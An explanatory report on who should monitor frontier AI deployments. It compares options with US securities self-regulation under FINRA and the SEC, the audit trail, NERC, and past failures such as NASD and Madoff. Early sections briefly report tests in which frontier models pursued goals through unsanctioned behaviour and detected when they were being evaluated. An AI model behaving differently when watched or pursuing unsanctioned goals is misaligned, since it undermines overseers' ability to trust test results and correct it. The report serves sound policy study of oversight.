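# Third-party monitoring of frontier AI deployments and the division of oversight responsibility

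## What oversight of a deployed AI system involves and who does it now

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The public uses these models to answer questions, other companies run them inside their software, and the developers' own staff use them for work. Overseeing such a system means finding out how it behaves in use and acting when it behaves badly. Third-party monitoring gives part of that work to a body other than the developer and the government, which leaves open who is responsible if the monitor misses something. The question became urgent in 2026, after a run of incidents at leading developers and a set of British government tests. According to Kevin Frazier's summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the tests showed how frontier models may pursue long-term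 goals through unsanctioned behaviour. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by July, experts at the Council on Foreign Relations thought that the industry and the Trump administration could soon converge on a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American securities brokers.

### Deployment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use, by its own people or by anyone else. In a public deployment, anyone can open the chatbot or pay to connect software to the model. In a restricted deployment, only selected customers have access, sometimes to a version with fewer guardrails than the public one. In an internal deployment, only the developer's own staff use the model. *Challenges to the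 Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", so a limited pilot counts.

Testing public products reveals little about a model that only employees or chosen customers can use. Brundage and colleagues think developers might keep certain dangerous systems internal, which would put some of the riskiest use where outsiders see least. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes Stix and colleagues as saying that governance of internal deployment was absent at the time.

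Even a public deployment is rarely under one company's control. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) traces a chain from the host (a cloud company or the developer itself) to the firms that build applications on the model, then to users, and then to people who never used the system, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter has entered into a chatbot. These parties have different information, and even developers and hosts have only part of it.

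### Monitoring, evaluation and audit

Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system in use. Stein and Dunlop report that some application providers scan chats to find state-backed hackers and close their accounts. An evaluation tests a system at a single point in time. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. An audit checks past conduct against a standard. Illinois has passed a law that provides for annual independent compliance audits beginning in 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*.

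The literature uses "monitoring" and "audit" more loosely. Rao and colleagues count any measurement after release as monitoring, whether or not it is continuous, and Brundage and colleagues count continuous monitoring as part of auditing. When a company promises "monitoring" or "an audit", readers therefore need to check whether anybody watches the system between tests.

Rao and colleagues give several reasons why monitoring is still needed after a good evaluation before release. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, while users do things that no tester thought of. A model can also give different outputs for the same input. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. This last reason is the most troubling because it weakens the evidence from the tests themselves, and more tests of the same kind may not fix that.

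Audits go out of date when a provider changes which model it serves under the name that customers' software calls. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that after 8 October 2026, the name gemini-3.7-flash no longer returned the model that an earlier audit would have examined, and neither the audit result nor the model's responses showed the switch. One remedy in the paper is to test a property across all of a provider's successive models, since evidence about a trait that persists through every version stays useful after the next change. This works for stable traits such as a persistent bias, but much less well for a hazardous ability that first appears in the newest version. Brundage and colleagues would instead attach validity conditions to each finding and let it lapse when the conditions fail. They would add fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring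 of anything that changes quickly.

There is also the matter of what to watch. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service stays up
- whether people find it transparent and of good quality
- whether it withstands attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the rules
- what it does to people on a large scale

An outside safety monitor would focus much more on misuse than on uptime, which developers already have strong commercial reasons to maintain. The NIST report drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts, but it still lists "who monitors?" as an open question.

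### Four jobs, and what delegation leaves behind

Oversight involves setting rules, monitoring, investigating and imposing consequences. Without rules, a monitor has nothing to compare conduct with. When monitoring turns up something odd, an investigator has to get the records, question the staff, and work out what happened and whose decision allowed it. Somebody must also have the power to impose consequences, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

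Suppose a monitor notices that a model now helps with network intrusions that it refused to help with a month earlier. Whether this is a violation depends on what the rules prohibit. The monitor's data will probably not show whether an engineer loosened a filter on purpose, so an investigator needs access that the monitor may lack. The developer can ignore the findings until a body with power over it acts.

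*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes three building blocks along similar lines: standards, ways to give regulators visibility, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. Visibility there covers both watching and investigating. The two should be treated separately, because a contract can supply routine data, but a reluctant company will usually open its files only to someone with legal power. The paper judges self-regulation unlikely to be enough without government intervention, even though several of its contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Not all contributors necessarily endorsed every claim.

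No single body has to do all four jobs. An agency may write the rule and let a private firm do the monitoring. The agency is still responsible for the result because it chose the firm, and it has to answer if the firm overlooks a disaster. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes this pattern in parliamentary government. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each is accountable to whoever delegated to them. A minister can hand a task to an agency but must still account for it to parliament. Those in the middle of the chain both hold others accountable and answer to someone themselves, as would a public agency that relied on a private AI monitor.

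American bank examiners already consider separately who monitors an AI system and who is accountable for its use. They do so under a framework for examining banks' use of AI that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued on 4 November 2026, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports. The framework creates no new requirements, but it gives examiners grounds to press a bank that has excellent monitoring of a system and no one accountable for its use.

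### The regulator, the intermediary and the target

Most accounts of regulation have two parties, a rule-maker and a rule-taker. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, put a third between them. In their model a regulator (R) works through an intermediary (I) to change the behaviour of a target (T):

R → I → T

For frontier AI, the target is the developer, the regulator is a public agency, and a third-party monitor would be the intermediary. The US Food and Drug Administration already oversees imported food this way. It has a limited number of inspectors, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors, who do the monitoring.

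A regulator brings in an intermediary to provide something it lacks: capacity on the ground, expertise, independence, or legitimacy in the eyes of those concerned. In AI, the usual argument is that regulators lack expertise. Frazier writes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog that existing government systems are not suited to detecting frontier risks or evaluating developers' mitigations.

Independence is harder to secure. A formally independent monitor may still depend on the target's fees, and a target that can choose among rival monitors can pick a lenient one. Accredited private auditors certified the Karachi factory shortly before it burned in 2012. In a later article, *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress how much depends on how intermediaries get their role and who selects them.

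The model also widens the idea of capture, in which one party dominates another so that the dominated party can no longer do its regulatory job freely. A developer may capture its monitor, but a monitor that knows far more than the agency may also come to lead the agency, and an agency may set up a monitor mainly to appear to be acting.

Companies whose main business isn't oversight can also act as intermediaries. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews proposals to use compute providers, the companies that rent out the processors on which models run, as record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They are well placed to do this because the firms that supply machines for training also handle requests to finished models. The objection is that checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking who trains a large model does not.

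Much outside scrutiny of AI involves an intermediary (the evaluator) and a target (the developer) but no regulator. Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public information depends on custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator who finds a serious fault may therefore have nobody to report it to except the developer.

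### Accountability, and four questions to test for it

Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum may question and judge that account, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

Publishing a safety report makes a company more transparent but does not by itself make it accountable, because the report gives a forum material to work with without creating one. Consequences must also be possible, though they need not follow every time, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, a monitor with no power to fine anyone can still be part of a working arrangement if a body with power takes up its findings.

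Bovens accepts self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, as a form of accountability. But a company can usually drop an obligation it has imposed on itself, so anyone judging a voluntary scheme should find out what would stop the company from abandoning it.

His definition yields four questions for any arrangement:

1. Who must explain its conduct, to whom, and what obliges it to do so?
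2. Can the forum put questions and get the information it needs to check the answers?
3. Can the forum pass judgement, and against what standard?
4. What consequences can follow, and who can impose them?

These questions are worth asking about the monitor as well as the developer, because a monitor that nobody can question is itself a weak point.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also agreed to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and review compliance.

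When the developer is the actor, the committee is the forum. It can presumably question management and judge the company against the Accord and the minimum internal standards that each company is to have in place by the same January date. The fourth question has no good answer outside the company, because a voluntary accord gives no public body the power to impose a penalty. When the auditor is the actor, the arrangement fails the test at the first question. The milestones CNA reported do not specify anyone to whom the auditor must explain what it missed, and the obvious candidate is the company that hired it.

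A forum with every power it needs may still struggle to identify which actor is responsible. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. When a deployed model does harm, those involved may include the developer, the host, an application builder and the monitor. He also describes a problem of many eyes, in which one actor answers to several forums that apply different criteria and reach different verdicts. Developers subject to state laws, federal agencies and their own auditors can expect some of these conflicts.

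### Who does the jobs in December 2026

Developers do most of the monitoring of frontier AI because they run the systems and hold much of the usage data. They also write many of the rules, in safety frameworks that California has required large developers to publish since January 2026. Outsiders test the systems by agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues record that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Investigation usually begins with the developer. California requires large developers to report critical incidents, and New York's statute takes effect in January 2027. In Congress, bills for independent audits, incident reporting and mechanisms to shut down dangerous systems had not become law as of late November, according to Tam's summary. Government has only partial power to impose consequences, and some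 of it comes from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

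## How US securities regulation divides the work

An American brokerage firm is subject to three layers of oversight. The firm must supervise its own staff. FINRA, a private not-for-profit company, writes rules for brokerages, watches their trading and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, supervises FINRA and can bring cases against firms itself. Congress set out the framework in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and has amended it many times since.

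FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members while a public agency supervises it. The stock exchanges are also SROs. In the regulator–intermediary–target model, the SEC is the regulator and FINRA is the intermediary, but FINRA has far more power than most intermediaries because it does all four jobs of oversight. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people registered to work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

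### Membership, money and the board

With narrow exceptions, section 15 of the Exchange Act forbids a broker to trade securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association. FINRA is currently the only one, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot switch to a more lenient association. Until 1983 a firm could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead, but Congress ended that option. Under the U.S. Code section *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, a group of brokers that wants to become a regulator must apply to the SEC, which must publish the application and let interested people comment.

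Compulsory membership also secures FINRA's funding, because a firm under investigation cannot stop paying its fees without leaving the business. Firms pay regulatory fees based on their revenue, trading volume and number of brokers. For 2026, FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects $1,089.2 million from these fees, $420.3 million from user fees (for qualification exams and registrations, for example) and $113.9 million from contracts, mostly with exchanges. FINRA budgets for operating expenses of $1,224.1 million and a staff of 3,812, down from 4,382 the year before, after a voluntary buyout. It files new fees with the SEC, which publishes the filings for comment.

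FINRA keeps fines separate from its ordinary income. It collected $77.6 million in fines in 2025, but it budgets as if none will be available, and staff pay does not depend on them. It also holds an investment reserve of about $2.3 billion, which began with the sale of its stake in the Nasdaq exchange and is enough to cover a year's spending. A reserve of that size makes an overseer less vulnerable to funding cuts than one that depends on a series of contracts.

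FINRA's board includes both industry and public governors. The Exchange Act requires fair representation of member firms and at least one director who represents investors and companies that issue securities. FINRA's by-laws go further and require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with three seats for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large firms, so that the largest brokerages do not fill every seat. Firms also supply advisory committee members and some of the people who judge disciplinary cases. Their involvement gives FINRA expertise, as FINRA says, but it also gives the industry a role in supervising itself. The SEC's powers are the main safeguard against this.

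### The SEC's powers over FINRA

FINRA can draft a rule but usually cannot bring it into force alone. Section 19(b) of the Exchange Act requires it to file the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days from publication, or 90 if it extends the period, to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review. The longer review must end within 240 days of publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC must approve a proposal that is consistent with the Act, even if its own staff would have written something different. On 15 September 2026, for instance, the SEC approved FINRA's Rule 3290 on outside activities after FINRA amended part of the text. Some filings, including many fee changes, take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

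Under section 19(c), the SEC can add to, delete or rewrite an SRO's rules through its own rulemaking, without waiting for FINRA to propose a change. This gives the public agency a backstop when the private body does nothing. It also affects what FINRA proposes, because FINRA knows that the SEC could write a stricter version.

One body can write rules that another enforces. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, another SRO, writes the rules for trading city and state bonds, and FINRA enforces them against its own members.

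Section 19(g) makes FINRA's enforcement work a legal duty. An SRO must comply with the Act, the SEC's rules and its own rules, and it must enforce compliance by its members "absent reasonable justification or excuse". To establish a breach, the SEC would have to show that FINRA neglected to enforce, for example by ignoring a pattern of complaints. Failing to notice a broker's fraud is not in itself a breach. A designer who wanted to hold a monitor responsible for every miss would need a stricter standard, and might then struggle to find a willing monitor.

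Under Section 19(h), the SEC can, after notice and a hearing, censure an SRO, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to a year or revoke it. It can also remove an officer or director who wilfully broke the law, abused their authority or failed without good reason to enforce the rules. It is hard to imagine the SEC revoking FINRA's registration, since some 3,200 firms would lose the only association that the law allows them to join, but lesser sanctions are more plausible. In 1996 FINRA, then called the National Association of Securities Dealers, settled a case with the SEC over failures of oversight, and under the settlement it had to build an electronic record of orders on Nasdaq.

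Congress oversees both the SEC and FINRA, and its audit arm, the Government Accountability Office, audits the SEC's oversight of FINRA. Bovens's four questions about accountability have answers for FINRA as well as for the brokers it monitors. FINRA must explain itself to the SEC, the SEC can examine FINRA's files, section 19(g) sets the standard FINRA must meet, and section 19(h) sets the penalties.

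### A common record of trading

A trader can hide the manipulation of a share price by spreading the activity across several exchanges, so that each exchange sees only a harmless-looking fragment. For years, regulators also saw only part of the trading in any one place. FINRA's older order record covered orders handled by its own members but did not directly receive activity on the exchanges, so FINRA had to collect the exchanges' data under separate agreements and convert them to one format before anyone could analyse them.

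The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 showed how inadequate this was. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that share indices briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. The SEC found that the existing data were not enough to fully reconstruct what had happened. In 2012 it ordered the SROs to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single record of orders and trades in US shares and exchange-listed options. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and the SROs reported the system complete in July 2024, twelve years after the order, even though there was a legal mandate and the industry was already used to reporting its trades.

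The record links reports from different companies. Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a second firm, which sends it to an exchange, where part of it trades and the investor cancels the rest. Each company reports the events it handled and gives each event an identifier. The system matches these identifiers from one company to the next in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain" and gives the sequence a single order number. A separate code for each customer lets regulators follow one person's trading across brokers and exchanges without seeing their name.

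Cancelled orders matter because some manipulation consists almost entirely of them. In spoofing, a trader places orders without intending to trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. Layering is a form of spoofing that uses several such orders at different prices. An older request system, the electronic blue sheets, gives regulators executed trades along with customers' names and addresses, but it leaves out orders that never traded. An investigator looking into spoofing may therefore need to find the pattern in the audit trail and then use the blue sheets to identify the trader.

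FINRA runs computer programs that search the data for such patterns and raise an alert when they find one. Analysts then judge whether the activity has an innocent explanation, since market makers, for example, routinely cancel large numbers of orders. The analysts close the alert, ask the firm for more information or pass the matter on for investigation. In a June letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) said it uses the audit trail to look for spoofing, insider trading and front running (trading ahead of a customer's order), and to decide what to check when it examines a firm. The data also reduce the number of records it has to request from firms.

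The 2016 plan assumed about 58 billion records a day, while FINRA processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025. That year it referred 1,729 matters, or about seven each trading day, to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement, though some of these came from sources other than market surveillance. FINRA also assessed about 15,000 investor complaints involving third parties, carried out 970 routine examinations chosen by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern.

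These figures measure activity, not how much misconduct the surveillance missed, and a monitor can increase its activity without catching more of what matters. FINRA also settles some problems without a formal case through its Rapid Remediation Program, which it has expanded. Firms in the program correct potentially systemic faults before a formal review, and FINRA counted 602 "remediated alerts" in 2025. The program probably gets faults fixed sooner, but an informal fix leaves outsiders less to inspect than a published disciplinary decision does.

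### Who should own the record

The SROs own the audit trail jointly, a FINRA subsidiary operates it under contract, and the SEC decides much of what it must contain. This arrangement has worked badly. In its June letter, FINRA described a committee in which each of 28 SROs had one vote and major decisions needed 19. Four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the votes, so as few as two groups could block a decision. FINRA had only one, even though it oversees the more than 40 percent of US share trading that takes place away from exchanges. Eleven years after the SROs filed their first funding plan, the system still had no permanent funding plan.

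The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. Much of the increase came from trading volumes that nobody had forecast. FINRA argued that whoever decides what the system must do should also have to fund it, and it asked the SEC to take over both. The argument is good, though FINRA also had money at stake. Its letter asked for repayment of the SROs' loans to the project, and its 2025 accounts showed $48.3 million of such loans outstanding.

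The SEC has cut the system back over the past two years. In February 2025 it let the SROs stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of individual American customers. That September it loosened the requirements for linking and reprocessing data, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements* describes. In January 2026 it ended all collection of customer and account information and let the SROs delete what they held. In March it shortened how long data must be kept and dropped some functions that regulators seldom used, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The system's 2026 budget came to about $156 million.

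Removing customers' names from the database answered critics who saw it as government surveillance of ordinary investors, and it left less to steal in a data breach. Investigators must now ask a broker which customer a code refers to, but they can still trace the trading itself. This suggests that a monitor can often spot suspicious conduct without knowing who is responsible, provided that someone keeps a record linking codes to names and has to hand it over on request.

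On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the consolidated audit trail. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, brokers and SROs would send the SEC or its appointed operator substantially the same information as now, and the SROs, by then numbering 29, would no longer own the system but would keep access to it. Congress would fund it through the SEC's budget. The government recovers that budget through fees on the SROs, which are likely to pass them on to brokers and investors, so the industry would still bear much of the cost. The SEC (2026) is taking comments for 60 days after the proposal's formal publication. Earlier in the year, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes of this kind were unlikely before late 2027.

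If the proposal is adopted, FINRA, a private body, will still do the daily monitoring, but it will search a record that the SEC owns. The SEC, a public agency, will control the evidence and could use it to check FINRA's conclusions.

### Hiring a monitor and handing over the duty

Every exchange has the same duty under section 19(g) to enforce the rules against its own members. Most pay FINRA to do much of this work, and the fees cover FINRA's costs. In 2025 FINRA ran cross-market surveillance for 26 SROs operating 35 stock and options exchanges. Its customers include the exchanges run by Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and Cboe, and they also buy investigations, examinations and disciplinary work.

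An exchange buys these services through a regulatory services agreement, which moves the work to FINRA but leaves the legal duty with the exchange. In orders approving new exchanges, the SEC has repeatedly said that the exchange keeps ultimate responsibility for regulating its market and primary liability for failures, unless the SEC has relieved it of that responsibility. The hired SRO can also be liable if it caused or contributed to the exchange's failure. If FINRA overlooks months of obvious spoofing on an exchange that has hired it, the SEC can bring a case against the exchange, and the contract alone is not a defense. Exchanges therefore have good reason to check FINRA's work, and they keep their own regulatory officers partly for this purpose.

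An exchange can transfer the duty itself only through a plan under SEC Rule 17d-2. The rule covers firms that belong to more than one SRO, which several bodies would otherwise examine for compliance with much the same requirements. About 375 FINRA members also belong to an exchange. The SROs agree in writing which of them will be responsible for which rules and firms, and file the plan with the SEC. The SEC publishes the plan and can declare it effective if it serves the public interest and protects investors. An SRO is then relieved of the responsibilities it gave up, to the extent the plan provides, and the SRO that accepted them must answer to the SEC for any failure.

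These plans are in everyday use. In 2026 the SEC issued an order titled *Program for Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities Pursuant to Rule 17d-2*, approving an amendment to a plan that covers certain trading rules and the rules on reporting to the audit trail. The plan's parties include the New York Stock Exchange and newcomers such as the Texas Stock Exchange.

| | Regulatory services agreement | Rule 17d-2 plan |
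|---|---|---|
| What moves | The work | The work and the legal responsibility |
| Who must agree | The exchange and FINRA | The SROs and the SEC |
| What it can cover | Any regulatory work the exchange chooses to buy | Rules the SROs have in common, for firms that belong to both |
| Who answers to the SEC for a failure | The exchange first, though FINRA may share liability | The SRO that accepted the responsibility |

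One FINRA analyst may work under both a 17d-2 plan and a services agreement on the same day. If a firm belongs to both FINRA and an exchange, a 17d-2 plan may make FINRA responsible for checking that the firm follows the rules the two bodies share. The exchange may also have its own rules, such as rules on how its market makers must quote prices. FINRA can check compliance with those under a services agreement, but the exchange remains responsible for them. An observer could not tell from the analyst's work which body is accountable and would have to read the plan or agreement.

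The SEC can safely relieve an exchange of its duty under a 17d-2 plan because the SRO that takes on the duty already has legal power over the same firms and already answers to the SEC. A private contractor without those powers would be poorly suited to the duty, since it could neither compel a firm to produce records nor punish it. For the same reason, a contract alone is a weak model for overseeing AI. The services agreement works because the exchange keeps its statutory duty. If a company with no such duty hires a monitor, the monitor takes on the work, but perhaps neither of them has any public responsibility for it.

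### One suspicious pattern, from alert to appeal

A hypothetical trader works for a brokerage that belongs to FINRA and two exchanges. The trader places several large sell orders on one exchange, waits for the price to dip, buys at the lower price on the other exchange, and then cancels the sell orders. The trader does this on 14 days in a month.

The brokerage is responsible for the first checks. FINRA rules require it to supervise its staff, and SEC rules require it to have controls on the orders it sends to exchanges. If its software should have detected the pattern but did not, the brokerage has committed a violation separate from the trader's.

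The brokerage and the exchanges report the orders to the audit trail, and each is responsible for the accuracy of its own reports. FINRA's program links activity on the two exchanges and raises an alert. An analyst reviews the timing and finds no ordinary trading strategy that explains it. If the analyst closes the alert by mistake, FINRA is responsible to the extent that it was policing its own rules or had accepted the exchange's responsibility under a 17d-2 plan. The exchange must answer to the SEC for any work FINRA was doing under a services agreement.

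Next, FINRA demands the brokerage's messages and order records, asks who was using the account, and questions the trader under oath. Its rules require members and their staff to cooperate, and it can bar people from the industry for refusing, but it cannot compel anyone else. If the orders came from a customer, such as a hedge fund that is not a FINRA member, FINRA can still investigate the brokerage for letting them through, but it has to refer the customer to the SEC or another authority. The SEC then decides whether to pursue the case, so from this point the public agency is responsible for what happens to the customer. FINRA says its insider-trading referrals, more than 450 of them in 2023, routinely lead to criminal and civil action.

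In this case the trader is a broker, so FINRA's enforcement staff can bring charges. Most cases end in a settlement. If this one does not, it goes to a panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. FINRA merged its enforcement, examination and market surveillance staff into one department in 2025, but the hearing officers work in a separate office. If the panel finds a violation, it consults published guidelines to choose a penalty. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people, suspended 235, expelled one firm and ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers.

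The trader has 25 days to appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee of industry and non-industry members. The council can reduce or increase the penalty, and FINRA's board may choose to review the case. Once the decision is final, FINRA must notify the SEC, and the trader has 30 days to apply for SEC review. The SEC can also review a case on its own initiative. It considers whether the trader did what FINRA found, whether that conduct broke the rules, and whether FINRA applied those rules in keeping with the Act. The SEC can set the penalty aside, or reduce it if it is excessive or oppressive, but cannot increase it. If the SEC thinks FINRA was too lenient, it can bring its own case against the trader. Finally, the trader can appeal to a federal court of appeals within 60 days of the SEC's decision.

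By then at least four bodies have judged the same conduct. These repeated reviews protect the accused, but they also let a determined defendant keep a case going for years. They subject the penalties of FINRA, a private body, to government review, which has become important as litigants challenge the constitutionality of its powers.

### Futures and electricity

Congress has used a similar arrangement for futures and related contracts. The National Futures Association (NFA) oversees firms that deal in them, roughly as FINRA oversees securities brokers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises the NFA and has also delegated to it the registration of firms and individuals. Most firms that handle customers' business must be members, and members can appeal NFA decisions to the CFTC. The main difference is that the NFA can usually put a new rule into force ten days after the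 CFTC receives it, unless the CFTC decides to review it. This is quicker than the SEC's process, but a harmful rule can take effect unreviewed if the CFTC is busy or short of staff.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the electricity grid. Congress created the legal basis for this role in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The standards bind every owner, operator and user of the main transmission grid, whether or not they are NERC members. Industry participants vote on draft standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. It can order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself, whereas the SEC can write FINRA's rules.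 If NERC's response is weak, FERC can only send it back, and any existing standard stays in force in the meantime.

FERC is stronger on enforcement. NERC delegates most of the monitoring to regional bodies under agreements that FERC must approve. A penalty can take effect only after NERC has filed it with FERC, which may review it. FERC can also investigate and fine a company without waiting for NERC.

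## Where financial self-regulation failed and how countries redrew it

The SEC gained much of its power over self-regulatory organizations (SROs) because they failed. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, expected the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door" that it hoped never to use, according to a Cato Institute article. In the late 1960s brokerages fell so far behind with their paperwork that more than a hundred failed or merged, and the New York Stock Exchange had let some weak ones keep trading. Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC more power to rewrite SRO rules and review disciplinary decisions. The American failures described below came later, when the SEC already had the power to step in.

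### An SRO that went easy on its members

In the early 1990s the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which later became FINRA, both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. These dealers, called market makers, bought shares at one price, sold them at a higher one, and earned the difference. They could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many shares they used only even eighths, so the difference could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the difference had been one eighth.

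Dealers who broke the convention sometimes faced harassment, and other dealers refused to trade with them. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the market makers had made an express agreement in a "smoke-filled room". In its 1996 report on the NASD, the SEC thought investors had suffered whether or not there was such an agreement. It also found that dealers shared information about customers' orders, reported trades late and failed to honour the prices they displayed.

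The NASD knew of facts pointing to the pricing convention by 1990 but did not investigate it properly. Outsiders exposed it in 1994, when two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that quotes for many heavily traded shares almost never used odd eighths, and a newspaper ran an investigative series on Nasdaq. The SEC then investigated for 19 months, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*.

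The investigation found that market makers had too much influence over the NASD's rules, discipline and decisions on who could join. The NASD was lax about late reports and dishonoured quotes, but much keener to pursue traders who used an automatic system for small orders to trade against dealers who had been slow to update their prices. The Los Angeles Times (1996) described a recording in which an NASD surveillance supervisor told a trader to file an inaccurate trade report.

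The SEC censured the NASD for breaching section 19(g), which required it to enforce the rules against its own members. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings. It committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and staff, gave its board a majority from outside the industry, and moved its regulatory work and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries. Dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

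The split reduced one conflict of interest, but it also meant that information had to pass between two organizations. In February 2005 the SEC reported that Nasdaq staff had noticed in 2002 that a firm was making sham trades to collect rebates from Nasdaq, but had failed to tell the regulatory subsidiary. Nasdaq was by then paying that subsidiary tens of millions of dollars a year to regulate its market.

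Of the American cases here, the NASD's is the strongest evidence against letting an industry police itself. The NASD had the legal power and enough information to act, but the people it should have acted against had a large say in what it did.

### Madoff and Stanford

In a Ponzi scheme, the organiser pays earlier investors with money from later ones and pretends that the payments are profits. Bernard Madoff ran one for at least 16 years, until December 2008. His clients' last statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious. The clients had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had put in, and a court-appointed trustee has since recovered much of that.

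Madoff's fraud was in his company's investment advisory business, which was the SEC's responsibility. The NASD, and later its successor FINRA, oversaw the company's brokerage. They examined it at least every other year for two decades and added an annual examination of trading from 1997, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. These examinations covered matters such as the brokerage's finances, supervision and internal controls. FINRA had no authority to inspect the advisory business, and Madoff did not register it with the SEC until 2006.

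That explains much, but not all, of FINRA's failure. A special committee of FINRA's board found that examiners had come across several facts that, at least with hindsight, they should have pursued (FINRA, 2009). An examiner who keeps too strictly to the remit may never ask why a brokerage's records are inconsistent with its advisory business.

The SEC had the authority but did worse. Its Inspector General found that the agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and conducted three examinations and two investigations, none of which uncovered his fraud. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009) quotes the Inspector General's report as saying that the complaints gave the agency "more than ample information" to justify a thorough inquiry. At one point, two SEC offices were examining Madoff without knowing about each other until he told them.

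The simplest way to check Madoff's trading was to compare the trades on clients' statements with records held by someone else. In 2004 SEC examiners drafted a letter asking the NASD for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. Two years later Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the central clearing house, where his trades should have appeared, but nobody followed it up properly. In a review published by the SEC (2009), consultants repeated parts of the examinations and concluded that a check against independent data would probably have revealed that the trades were fictitious.

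The Inspector General looked for corruption but reported to the SEC that he had found no evidence that any staff connection with Madoff or his family had influenced the work. This makes the failure harder to fix with conflict-of-interest rules alone, since the examiners seem mostly to have been inexperienced and too ready to accept Madoff's explanations.

Allen Stanford's fraud lasted about as long. His bank in Antigua sold certificates of deposit, supposedly safe savings products with unusually high returns, and his Houston brokerage recommended them to American customers. The loss came to $7.2 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra must review its exam process for broker-dealers* (2009). The head of Antigua's regulator, which was responsible for the bank, was taking bribes from Stanford. The NASD and the SEC both oversaw the brokerage.

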